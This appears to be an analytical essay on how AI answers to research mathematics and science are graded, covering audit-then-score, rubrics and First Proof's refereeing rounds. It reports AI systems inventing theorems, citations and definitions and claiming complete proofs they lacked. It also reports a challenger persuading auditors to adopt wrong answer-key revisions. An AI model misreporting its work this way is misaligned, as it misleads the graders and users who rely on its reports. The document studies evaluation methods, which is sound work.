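Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose a procedure called *audit-then-score* for cases where the key is likely to contain errors. They developed it for checking claims in long AI-written research reports. Each entry in the key has a verdict and a written rationale, and the procedure has four steps:

1. An AI system, the challenger, gives its own verdict on every claim.
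2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits evidence and a rationale.
3. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares this rationale with the one in the key and revises the entry if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The evaluators score the challenger against the revised key.

Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check claims from reports in their own fields. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Roughly four in five of the test claims were unsupported, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored about 80 percent. The specialists must have accepted many of the inserted errors.

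They then audited three increasingly strong AI challengers, and the key's accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account of the project, attributes the improvement to auditing being easier than labeling from scratch, because an auditor compares two concrete cases and doesn't also have to find the evidence. Some of the gain may come from looking at a claim more than once. The three audit rounds together took about a third of the total expert time.

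A challenger who argues well for a wrong verdict can persuade the auditor to put it into the key. On 23 of the 143 hidden claims in the first audit, the expert had been right and the challenger was wrong. The experts kept the correct verdict on 19 of these and gave it up on 4. On another 40 claims, the expert had been wrong and the challenger was right, and the experts adopted the correction on 32. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and all 16 errors stayed in the key.

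If each verdict is treated as simply "supported" or "unsupported", the challenger was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 percent. It agreed with the original key on 80 claims (56 percent) and with the revised key on 116 (81 percent). The audit made the key much more accurate, but it also turned a 17-point underestimate of the challenger's accuracy into an 8-point overestimate. Of the 20 wrong answers that earned credit under the revised key, 4 came from persuasion and 16 from errors that the expert and the challenger shared. The audit missed those shared errors because only disagreements triggered a review.

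The same bias affects corrections to other answer keys. Huang and colleagues examined the cases where their fact-checking system disagreed with SciFact, a set of scientific claims with expert labels, and raised the system's estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. An audit restricted to disagreements could only have raised the estimate or left it unchanged. Also auditing a random sample of the agreements would show how many shared errors remain.

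Persuasion could become a bigger problem if developers train systems to win these disputes, since the experts gave way in 4 of 23 cases to a challenger that nobody had trained to mislead them. Hidden claims with known answers help to detect this, but known answers are usually unavailable for the disputes that most need an auditor. Huang and colleagues also plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts. They tried requiring a human and an AI auditor to agree on each revision, which raised accuracy from 86 to 88 percent in one round and lowered it from 90.9 to 90.2 percent in the next. They intend to rely mainly on AI auditors in future, which is cheaper but riskier if the auditor and the challenger have learned the same mistakes.

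A reference revised in this way is no longer independent of the tested system. Huang and colleagues keep dated versions of the reference and record which version each result was graded against. Evaluators who do this can publish the system's score on both the old and new versions, so readers can see how much of the score depends on revisions the system proposed.

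## Turning a human solution into a grading standard

Even when the human solution is correct, graders have to decide how much of it an AI answer must match. They can require the same final value, the same stated result or the same steps. They can also read the whole argument and use the human solution only as a guide. Stricter standards take more work, and under each of these standards some wrong answers pass or some right ones fail.

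### Matching a final value

The grader needs only the reference value and the last line of the AI answer to mark it right or wrong. This works even for research questions if each has exactly one answer. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions Benchmarks in Leipzig, a collection of 100 such questions from 49 mathematicians.

Most of the effort goes into wording the question. For the short-answer half of FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues told writers to define every variable and fix the units and sign conventions. One question asks where a small mass can rest near two larger orbiting bodies. The reference answer is −R[1 + (5/12)α], where R is the distance between the bodies and α is one body's share of their total mass. The question includes an instruction to drop the higher powers of α, without which a more exact answer would look different from the reference. The model grader also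 has instructions to accept equivalent expressions, other names for the same compound, and numbers that agree after rounding, such as 6.69 and 6.7.

Phrases are harder to match than numbers. A biology question asks what causes a change in how cells splice a gene's RNA, and the reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". The answer "how fast the cell transcribes the gene" means the same thing. But "how tightly the DNA is packed" is arguably a cause one step further back, so the grader has to decide whether it counts.

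Lucky guesses pass this test, and so do bad derivations whose errors cancel. The test also fails correct answers if the grader doesn't recognize an equivalent form, or if the question has several good answers. Problem 9 in First Proof's second round had several, because Corteel and Lentfer asked for a *combinatorial interpretation* of certain coefficients, which means a collection of objects whose number always equals the coefficient. Different collections can have the same size. For example, there are six ways to order three letters or to pick two people out of four.

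Three AI systems gave correct formulas that differed from the human formula and from one another, so a grader who compared the formulas as text would have failed all three. The harness ProofCouncil counted ordered set partitions, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro counted triples made of two integers and an ordered set partition, and a harness from UCLA combined a permutation with a partition. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three passed with minor revisions, and that the referees found ProofCouncil's interpretation simpler than the human one but more contrived.

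A program could instead evaluate each formula for small cases and compare the numbers. This would catch most wrong formulas, but it could not prove that a formula is correct. It would also accept an answer that merely restated the definition of the coefficients, which gives the right numbers without interpreting anything.

### Comparing the stated result

Here the grader ignores the argument and compares only the two conclusions, as a model grader did for Ansatz's third-round results. The conclusions may agree or contradict each other, or one may go further than the other.

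First Proof's second round shows what this method misses, because referees also read the arguments. Four of the ten problems had a yes-or-no answer. The table compares the verdicts with the submissions' conclusions, as far as the referee summaries reveal them.

| Question | Human answer | Submissions with the same conclusion | Of these, passed by the referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a structure with certain symmetries exist? (Problem 1) | Yes | 3 of 4 | 3 |
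| Does the heat equation have at most one equilibrium? (Problem 5) | Yes | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Is the space contractible? (Problem 7) | No | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Does a symmetry extend to a larger structure? (Problem 8) | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0 |

Comparing conclusions would have passed twelve submissions, but the referees passed only eight of them. It would not have failed any correct answer, because the referees also rejected both submissions that argued for the opposite of the human answer. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier point that disagreement with a key is more informative than agreement.

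If a question says "prove that", it already contains the conclusion, and the grader can check only whether the system proved it. On Guth's problem in metric geometry, UCLA's harness instead proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Such a switch can be hard to see. One task in *PACE* asks the solver to show that one of two closely related sequences of points eventually stays on a certain surface. A proof about the other sequence would use the same vocabulary and look just as plausible. To catch it, the grader has to compare the exact objects and assumptions in the proved statement with those in the question.

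### Scoring steps against a rubric

Each question in the research half of FrontierScience has a 10-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Each rubric item is supposed to state a specific condition, such as writing down a particular equation. Wang and colleagues count 7 points as a success, and the question writers calibrated the problems so that a successful solution would earn 7 or 8.

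Unlike a verdict of right or wrong, a rubric can show how far an unsuccessful answer got. But the threshold lets some wrong answers pass. In a plasma physics question, deriving the condition under which a wave becomes unstable is worth 1.5 points, so an answer could get the condition wrong and still pass with 8.5. An early mistake can also lose several points. The same rubric gives one point for the general formula relating the wave's frequency to its wavelength and another for the simplified formula in a cold plasma. The simplified formula follows from the general one, so an algebra mistake will probably lose both points, even though the guidelines call for independent items.

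A rubric can also penalize a good answer for giving a different explanation. One chemistry question asks how a weak base can start a reaction that seems to need a stronger one. The rubric awards a point for proposing that the base first forms a complex with the oxidant and identifying this as the key to the reaction. An answer that argues well for another mechanism loses the point. The model grader can't correct this, because its instructions require it to treat the rubric as "the gold standard" even if it judges the answer right and the rubric wrong. This makes the scores more consistent, but it also lets every mistake in the rubric affect them.

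Rubric writers must also decide what a solution may take for granted. *QEDBench* (2026) describes two rubrics, both written by GPT-5.2 Pro, for the same university-level proofs. One imitates undergraduate grading and relies on the course's textbook definitions. The other requires the proof to be fundamentally correct and allows knowledge common among experts. A proof that cites an advanced theorem could lose points under the course rubric and none under the expert rubric.

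The weights can decide whether an incomplete proof passes. Payne and Wang's problem (Problem 8 in the table) has three steps: finding the answer, constructing a map and verifying that it works. ProofCouncil seems to have managed everything except the verification, where it cited papers for a "fact" that is not in the literature. If each step were worth a third of the points, it would score 6.7 out of 10, just short of a FrontierScience success. It would pass if the verification were worth slightly less. The referees hesitated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the proof.

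### Rubrics for long reports

A literature report can be good in many ways, so instead of writing a model report first, experts often write criteria that list what a good report should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 research questions with 2,593 human-written criteria, 20 to 43 per question. One person drafted each question's rubric, a second reviewed it until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The contributors had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists.

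Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ between −5 and +5, with negative weights for faults. The model grader's verdict mᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

One question is whether social media has done society more good or harm. Three of its criteria are covering at least five areas of society (+5), mentioning a policy response (+3), and making sweeping claims without citations (−4). Suppose a report covers five areas, mentions no policy response, and makes a few unsupported claims, which the grader counts as partly meeting the last criterion. On these three criteria, it earns 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 of 8 possible points, or 37.5 percent. Sharma and colleagues also tried yes-or-no verdicts, treating "partly" as "no". The report then loses no points for the unsupported claims, and its score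 rises to 62.5 percent.

Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, so a report that fails one is inadequate. But the formula lets a report make up for missing a mandatory item worth 5 points by meeting optional items worth 3 and 2. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a report that scores 60 percent may have dangerous gaps or may only lack polish. Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by requiring a report to meet every mandatory criterion before its optional points count.

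About 39 percent of the criteria concern things the question doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. A short report that correctly answers only what the user asked can therefore lose many points. Longer reports scored somewhat higher for all three systems tested, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.28. This may be because they contain more useful information, but the study didn't vary length while keeping the information the same.

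Perplexity, which sells an AI research tool, designed a rubric with much harsher penalties for *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks are adapted from requests by the company's users and have an average of 39 criteria each, about half of which concern factual accuracy. The grader decides only whether the report meets each criterion, and the weights range from +20 down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. If a task had 30 positive criteria worth 10 points each, a single dangerous recommendation would wipe out a perfect score, which a maximum penalty of 5 points could not do.

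An expert drafted each DRACO rubric in 45 to 60 minutes with help from a language model, and another expert reviewed it. Perplexity then ran its own system on the task. If the system scored above 90 percent, as it did on about 45 percent of tasks, the task went back to the first expert. This is adversarial filtering again, but it can change the criteria as well as the questions, so the rubrics are not independent of a system they are used to grade. Perplexity's system still came first with 70.5 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search at 59.8 percent. However, the tasks came from Perplexity's own users and the company designed the benchmark, which may have favored its system.

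Using a language model to write criteria has risks. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria, agreement between human and model graders fell by 15 to 20 points. Including short examples in the human-written criteria raised agreement by a few points. Zhong and colleagues had experts work with a model over at least six exchanges and then revise the result, which is probably safer than automatic rewriting.

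### Building a rubric from several solutions

If a problem has several human solutions, the grader can choose the one that most resembles the AI answer. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, do this for olympiad problems, using solutions from an online forum. A language model carries out five steps:

1. It sorts the human solutions into groups that take similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the answer under review and uses it as the reference.
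3. It breaks the reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It distributes 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the answer, including contradictions with the reference, and awards the points.

This protects an unusual answer if some human has already taken the same approach. Research problems usually have only one human solution, so this protection is rarely available. The method also treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the answer, even if the reference is wrong.

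Mahdavi and colleagues tried two ways of distributing the points. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. The other gives points for *milestones*, which are intermediate statements that the answer must prove in the same or an equivalent form. Both brought the model's grades closer to human grades than a plain rubric did, but combining them did not help. On one set of contest solutions, the average distance from the human grade was 1.33 points with the difficulty weights, 1.26 with milestones and 1.50 with both. They suggest that the two conflict because an idea's difficulty depends on the route the reference takes, while different routes can reach the same milestone. If so, a rubric for research proofs should use milestones where it can, since answers are more likely to take a new route in research than in contests.

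### Separating partial credit from the verdict

*PACE* handles new routes by giving partial credit and judging completeness separately. Each of its 51 theorems has 6 to 17 checkpoints, worth 100 points in total. A checkpoint consists of two supporting claims and a central claim, and a model grades each claim from 0 to 4. A claim cannot get more than 2 if something it depends on got less than 3. For example, if the supporting claims in a 15-point checkpoint get a 4 and a 2 and the central claim gets a 4, the central claim is capped at 2 and the checkpoint earns 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 10 points. The grader can also deduct 3, 10 or 30 points for gaps that the claim grades do not already reflect.

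The result is a *proof score* out of 100. A second measure counts only the weight of checkpoints that the answer establishes in full. If a theorem has four equally weighted checkpoints, an answer that completes two and leaves out the others gets 50 on both measures. An answer that gets halfway on every checkpoint also has a proof score of 50, but 0 on the second measure.

The grader judges whether the proof is complete by checking that the answer reaches the required conclusion, uses only permitted assumptions, and justifies every inference it relies on. Neither number determines this verdict. Suppose the reference proves that A implies B and B implies C. An answer that instead proves D and derives C from D may lose points for missing the checkpoint B, but it is still complete.

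The separate verdict makes a practical difference. The table shows three of the six systems tested.

| System | Average proof score | Complete proofs (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| One model told to check its own work | 60.9 | 14 |
| QED, a harness with several agents | 62.2 | 9 |
| PACE | 75.2 | 20 |

QED has a slightly higher proof score than the self-checking model but completes five fewer proofs. It might be the better choice for someone who wants partial results to build on, but not for someone who needs finished theorems.

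### Reading the whole argument

In First Proof's second round, the referees read each answer in full and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or fit for rejection. They compared the answers with the human solutions in their reports, so they evidently had access to those solutions. Referees can still pass a wrong answer because they overlook an error, or fail a right one because they can't follow it or distrust its approach. The heat equation problem and a problem about biased coins show why reading answers in full is worth the extra work.

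In Problem 5, the randomly disturbed heat equation includes a sharp push wherever the temperature is zero. Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti asked whether the equation has at most one *invariant measure*, a statistical equilibrium that the equation preserves. The push is too irregular for the standard methods, so the human solution proves a weaker property that concerns only the long run, and shows that this is enough to guarantee at most one invariant measure.

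ProofCouncil took a different approach. It first used the stochastic sewing lemma, which the human authors had used differently, to prove a lemma that controls the effect of the push. This allowed it to return to a classical argument and show that, after any fixed amount of time, every event that has probability zero in the equilibrium of the simpler equation without the push also has probability zero in the full equation. Abouzaid and colleagues describe this as a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human one, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

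A 10-point rubric based on the human proof might have given 3 points for estimates that control the push, 5 for the long-run property and 2 for deducing that the equilibrium is unique. ProofCouncil would then have earned at most 5 points and failed. Both proofs would have met a more general milestone, such as "controls the push well enough to rule out a second equilibrium". But a rubric writer who has seen only one proof may not know which of its steps are optional.

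ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the same conclusion and claimed a complete proof. At the crucial point, it cited a theorem as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. A second equilibrium could consist entirely of the exceptional states, so the proof assumed what it needed to show. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error. A grader with the human solution would at least know where to look, because the human authors needed new estimates to prove uniqueness, and any proof that relies on a citation at this point deserves a careful check.

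### When the human solution is partial

In Problem 3, Milojević and Sudakov considered a set of biased coins, each of which lands heads with probability p and carries a share of a total weight of 1. They asked for which p the coins that land heads have a combined weight of at least p with probability at least p, no matter how the weight is divided.

Simple examples show that this fails for many values of p. With three coins of equal weight and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads for the weight to reach 0.4. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is too low. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal coins rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. The inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but Milojević and Sudakov could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the question with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture,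 which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum, so that they could use a partial proof of that conjecture.

ProofCouncil settled different cases. It gave the counterexamples above 1/3 and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive integer k, which includes 1/2 and 1. It also proved it for p = 2/k with k at least 6, which appears to be new. Its method used a condition that is a case of the conjecture in another form, but its answer didn't make that connection, so it missed the partial proof that would have given it the human result as well. A grader who required the human range of p, or made the connection the main item in a rubric, would have failed it, but all three referees recommended minor revisions because what it proved was correct and partly new.

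The other submissions show that a partial reference can be useful. A harness from Princeton conjectured that the inequality always holds only for p = 0 and p = 1/k. The human result contradicts this, because it covers every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both claimed to prove the inequality up to 1/3. Their claims are consistent with the human result and go far beyond it, so someone comparing only the stated results might have ranked them above ProofCouncil and the human solution.

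But Milojević and Sudakov had written beforehand that proving the inequality up to 1/3 might be as hard as proving the whole conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for almost 40 years. A short proof from known results was therefore suspicious. Both submissions relied on two lemmas that they attributed to the literature, and the referees could not find either lemma in the cited sources. The referees also constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas.

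### Finding the hard step

The human solution remains useful when an AI system takes a different route, because it gives the grader a known result and an idea of where the difficulty lies. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an older paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Guth had explained in advance that the main novelty was a way to distinguish this problem from a simpler, already solved one. An answer that cites Guth's earlier work for the entire result skips that step, so the grader knows to check the citation first.

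A human solver's account of why a problem is hard can also mislead a grader. Before the test, Mattingly listed several classical methods that the irregular push seemed to rule out in the heat equation problem. One of them relied on Girsanov's theorem, which describes how probabilities change when a push is added to a random process. ProofCouncil used the same theorem. A grader who treated the listed methods as dead ends might have stopped reading there. It is safer to look for where the answer overcomes the difficulty, which here was the lemma that controls the push. The referees found it, but complained that ProofCouncil should have explained the lemma's importance before proving it.

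## Expert referees in three rounds of unpublished mathematics

The referees who found ProofCouncil's lemma worked under rules that First Proof had written a few months earlier, after a first round with hardly any rules. First Proof gave no grades in the first round, in February 2026. In the second, in June, referees gave each answer one of four verdicts. In the third, in October, they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, with negative marks for wrong answers.

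### February: open participation and no grades

Anyone could try the first round's ten questions with any AI system. Participants ran the systems themselves, and mathematicians discussed the answers on Zulip, a chat platform. The organizers' website defined a solution as a proof that an AI system finds without human mathematical ideas and that meets the published literature's standards of rigor and citation, but nobody enforced this definition. Abouzaid and colleagues later described the judgment of correctness in this round as "informal community consensus."

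The consensus was vague even about how many problems had been solved. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the AI systems together solved "maybe eight" of the ten, and says they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." According to the magazine, errors escaped notice when an answer cited a real theorem but claimed a stronger version of it, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

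Wrong answers take up a reader's time because the reader has to work through them to learn that they are wrong. If nine of ten submitted proofs fail and each takes a day to read, an expert spends ten days finding one correct proof. The participants in February did not have to do this reading and had no reason to hold back a doubtful answer.

Nobody could be sure how much human help went into the answers either. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI called its effort "a fast sprint" and said it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous experiment with the organizers.

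### June: refereeing on the model of a journal

For the second round, First Proof ran the systems itself and organized the grading like peer review at a mathematics journal. According to Nature, this round was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem, and three harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, mainly from ETH Zürich, and the UCLA harness used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system could write up to 12 pages per problem. They produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6.

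Each problem had three of the thirty referees who met at Harvard in early June, and two or three of them read each solution. They could ask each other to clarify a piece of mathematics, but the editors told them to make their own judgments and to give correctness the most weight. They chose among four verdicts:

- *essentially flawless*, when any remaining disagreement is about style
- *minor revisions*, for a few errors that are easy to correct
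- *major revisions*, for a flaw that takes significant work to address
- *reject*, when the strategy is not clearly salvageable

The editors then read the reports and settled on one verdict for each solution. The two better verdicts counted as a pass.

Some referees asked where one category ended and the next began. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the field correcting it. The verdict is minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in the correction not to review it, and major revisions otherwise.

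This test depends on how much checking remains, and only indirectly on the size of the error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for the Möbius band problem credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth construction, but his surface is less smooth than the proof required. Halpern and Weaver built the first suitable one in 1977. Anyone can replace the reference, so the referees did not lower the verdict. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras (a kind of algebra of infinite matrices), took a correct approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the argument. Someone would then have to check the new mathematics, so the solution needed major revisions and did not pass.

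| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure with certain symmetries | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Möbius band | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Biased coins | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Heat equation | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices built from trees | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
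| 7. Contractible space | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Extending a symmetry | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Combinatorial interpretation | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's single pass probably understates what it could do, because its developers found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls.

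A pass meant that a specialist could finish the proof without another referee, so a proof could pass with mistakes in it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists each referee's recommendation and separates requests for better citations from requests for mathematical corrections. Of the 17 solutions that passed, 9 had at least one referee who asked for a mathematical correction. Nobody tested whether the AI system could have made these corrections.

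### How far the June referees agreed

The same list contains 100 recommendations for the 39 solutions. For 38 of the solutions, all the referees agreed on whether the answer should pass. The exception was the UCLA harness's answer about the contractible space, for which two referees recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions. Although its arguments were correct, all three thought it unfit for publication because it was far too long and relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. The editors passed it under their rule that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions.

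Agreement this close is reassuring, but strangers working alone would agree less often. The referees sat in the same building and could ask each other about the mathematics, and the referees for ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 debated the verdict. Referees who agreed could also have missed the same error. One of the three who approved the UCLA harness's proof for Problem 6 cautioned that its interleaved technical arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line."

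The finer distinctions were less stable. For the contractible space, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus received the same recommendations. In each case, one referee found the solution essentially flawless, one asked for better citations and one asked for a mathematical correction. Yet the editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless and recommended minor revisions to Momus's. They had read the full reports, in which referees objected to Momus's notation, so they may have been right to separate the two. Still, the number of "flawless" answers is a weaker basis for comparing systems than the number of passes.

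### Long on the easy steps, short on the hard one

The referees repeatedly complained that answers spelled out routine steps and omitted hard ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8, for example, was clear and readable but spent a long time on easy material. For the crucial step, it gave only one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited several important books and papers unrelated to the claim. In the middle of a difficult proof for Problem 9, the UCLA harness explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

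A likely reason is that training data contains many textbook arguments similar to the routine steps, but nothing similar to the hard step of an unpublished result. Whatever the cause, a referee can start by looking for the place where the level of detail suddenly drops.

All four systems failed to solve Guth's problem in metric geometry, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem for it and cited Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Guth. The exact number makes the citation look more trustworthy, but it also means the referee has only one proposition to look up.

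Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee showed they were false by scaling every side of both boxes by a factor of c, which multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. Since both sides are positive, neither inequality can hold at every scale, because the right side grows faster than the left as c increases and shrinks faster as c approaches zero. A check like this takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the rest of the proof.

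ProofCouncil made nontrivial progress on the problem beyond the existing literature and found some of the ideas in Guth's own proof, though not the most novel one. It stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. It had reduced that result to a complicated inequality but gave no argument that the inequality is true.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error in the heat equation problem was much harder to find. It used a theorem that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for all of them. The answer correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, and it called another property the "key point" but then failed to establish it.

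A toy example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a particle can be anywhere between 0 and 1, or at the point 2. From any position between 0 and 1, it jumps at each step to a random point in that range, but from 2 it never moves. An even spread between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. Under that equilibrium, the point 2 has probability zero, so the particle jumps from almost every position. But staying at 2 forever is also an equilibrium, so a proof that ignores that point would wrongly conclude that there is only one equilibrium.

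Anyone with access to Guth's paper can see that the proposition was invented. A referee has to know the misused theorem's exact conclusion to catch the other error, and notice that "almost every" is not enough at this point in the argument. Software that only checks whether a cited paper exists would miss both errors, since both papers are real.

Other answers were wrong from the start. For Problem 10, which asked for a proof that a certain algebra is "properly proximal", Momus invented a plainly wrong definition of the term. It also cited a paper written before the concept was defined for algebras this general. For Problem 1, it tried to prove the opposite of the true answer and spent most of its text verifying an unnecessary hypothesis that it had added.

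The quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was readable but failed, while its proof for Problem 6, which one referee called "not well written", was essentially flawless. ProofCouncil described a Möbius band made of six triangles without a figure, and the referees were impressed once they had worked out the description.

In at least 5 of the 22 failing solutions, the AI system admitted that the proof was incomplete, but this made no difference to the verdict. ProofCouncil's honest partial result on Guth's problem and ChatGPT's invented theorem were both rejected, though the partial result is far more useful to a mathematician and takes less time to assess. The referee summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failing answers. Its prompt may have discouraged them with the instruction to "not return until a complete proof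 is achieved."

### October: three scores and a penalty

The third round addressed both problems. On October 8 and 9, thirty reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University scored anonymized solutions from five systems, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. According to *Continual Graph Memory*, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a skipped problem scored 0. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

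The separate scores make the results easier to interpret. In June, "minor revisions" could mean a missing citation, an unreadable proof or a small mathematical error. In October, a correct but badly written proof received a high score for correctness and a low one for exposition. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model it mainly relies on, so the harness seems to have improved the scholarship as well as the mathematics.

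The table shows the correctness results. The last column, which is an illustration and not the official score, gives each system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for any other answer and 0 for a problem it left out.

| System | Main base model | Correct | Left out | Illustrative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | −2 |
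| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean is an academic team's harness, and Siege is one that Anthropic provided. Humanize runs on Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did from a single prompt, even though both used the same model, so extra software and extra calls don't always help. Only GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search, and the published scores don't show how much the lack of it hurt Siege and Humanize, the two systems with the lowest counts.

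First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. OpenAI's count did rise by two, from five to seven, but ProofCouncil's rose by three, from six to nine. ProofCouncil's increase is two only if its June count includes Problem 6, which it never answered because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers.

There is a good argument for crediting ProofCouncil with Problem 6. It had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the other nine problems, and ChatGPT solved Problem 6 without difficulty, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil's answer would have been judged essentially flawless. ChatGPT's own answer came from a separate retry, so counting ProofCouncil's missing answer as a failure treats the two systems unequally. This ambiguity probably explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its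 hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" of the ten. But the official June count is six, and Problem 6 should not count as solved by ProofCouncil when nobody has read its answer.

### When a doubtful answer is worth submitting

Suppose an AI system has written an answer that is correct with probability p. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, its expected score is

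p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

With a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than one half. Leaving the problem out scores 0, so a system maximizes its expected total by submitting only answers that are more than 50 percent likely to be correct. If the penalty is k points, the expected score is p − k(1 − p), and submitting raises the expected total only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 75 percent for a penalty of 3 points and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in June, submitting even an answer with a 1 percent chance of being correct raises the expected total.

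The October threshold differed from 50 percent for some answers because First Proof averaged several referees' marks. If flawed answers are expected to average −0.5, a system should submit any answer with more than a one-third chance of being right. A threshold below one half may suit partial results, which can be worth reading even if they don't solve the problem.

Siege was the only system that left problems out. It submitted five answers, and three were correct. Under the simple rule, submitting the other five would have helped it only if more than half of them had been correct. Leaving them out also spared the referees about 13 reports, at the June average of 2.6 per solution.

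Humanize submitted answers to all ten problems, and every one contained major errors. A penalty for wrong answers can only deter a system that can detect at least some of its errors. If a system is 80 percent confident in each of ten answers but only three are correct, it will submit all ten and finish with −4 points.

The way First Proof announced the results also weakened the incentive. The headline gives the number of problems solved, where a wrong answer counts the same as a missing one, so a company that cares mostly about the headline should still submit everything. MerLean beats Siege four to three by that count but loses −2 to 1 on the illustrative total. First Proof could strengthen the incentive by leading with the average correctness score, or by reporting the number of wrong answers alongside the correct ones.

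### The price of answers and the price of grading

In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. Momus cost about $1,000 at list prices, ProofCouncil $3,186 and the UCLA harness $4,799. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as a single prompt to the same base model and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT, although it came closer to passing Problem 8.

ProofCouncil's spending was more productive but very uneven. It spent between $36 and $86 on each of Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, about $215 in total, and both it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved all four. It spent between $313 and $951 on each of the other five problems it attempted, about $2,970 in total. Two of those five solutions passed, on the biased coins and heat equation problems, and ChatGPT had failed both. ProofCouncil spent the most on Guth's problem, which it did not solve. Nearly all of the extra money went to problems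 that a single prompt could not solve, at roughly $1,500 for each additional pass.

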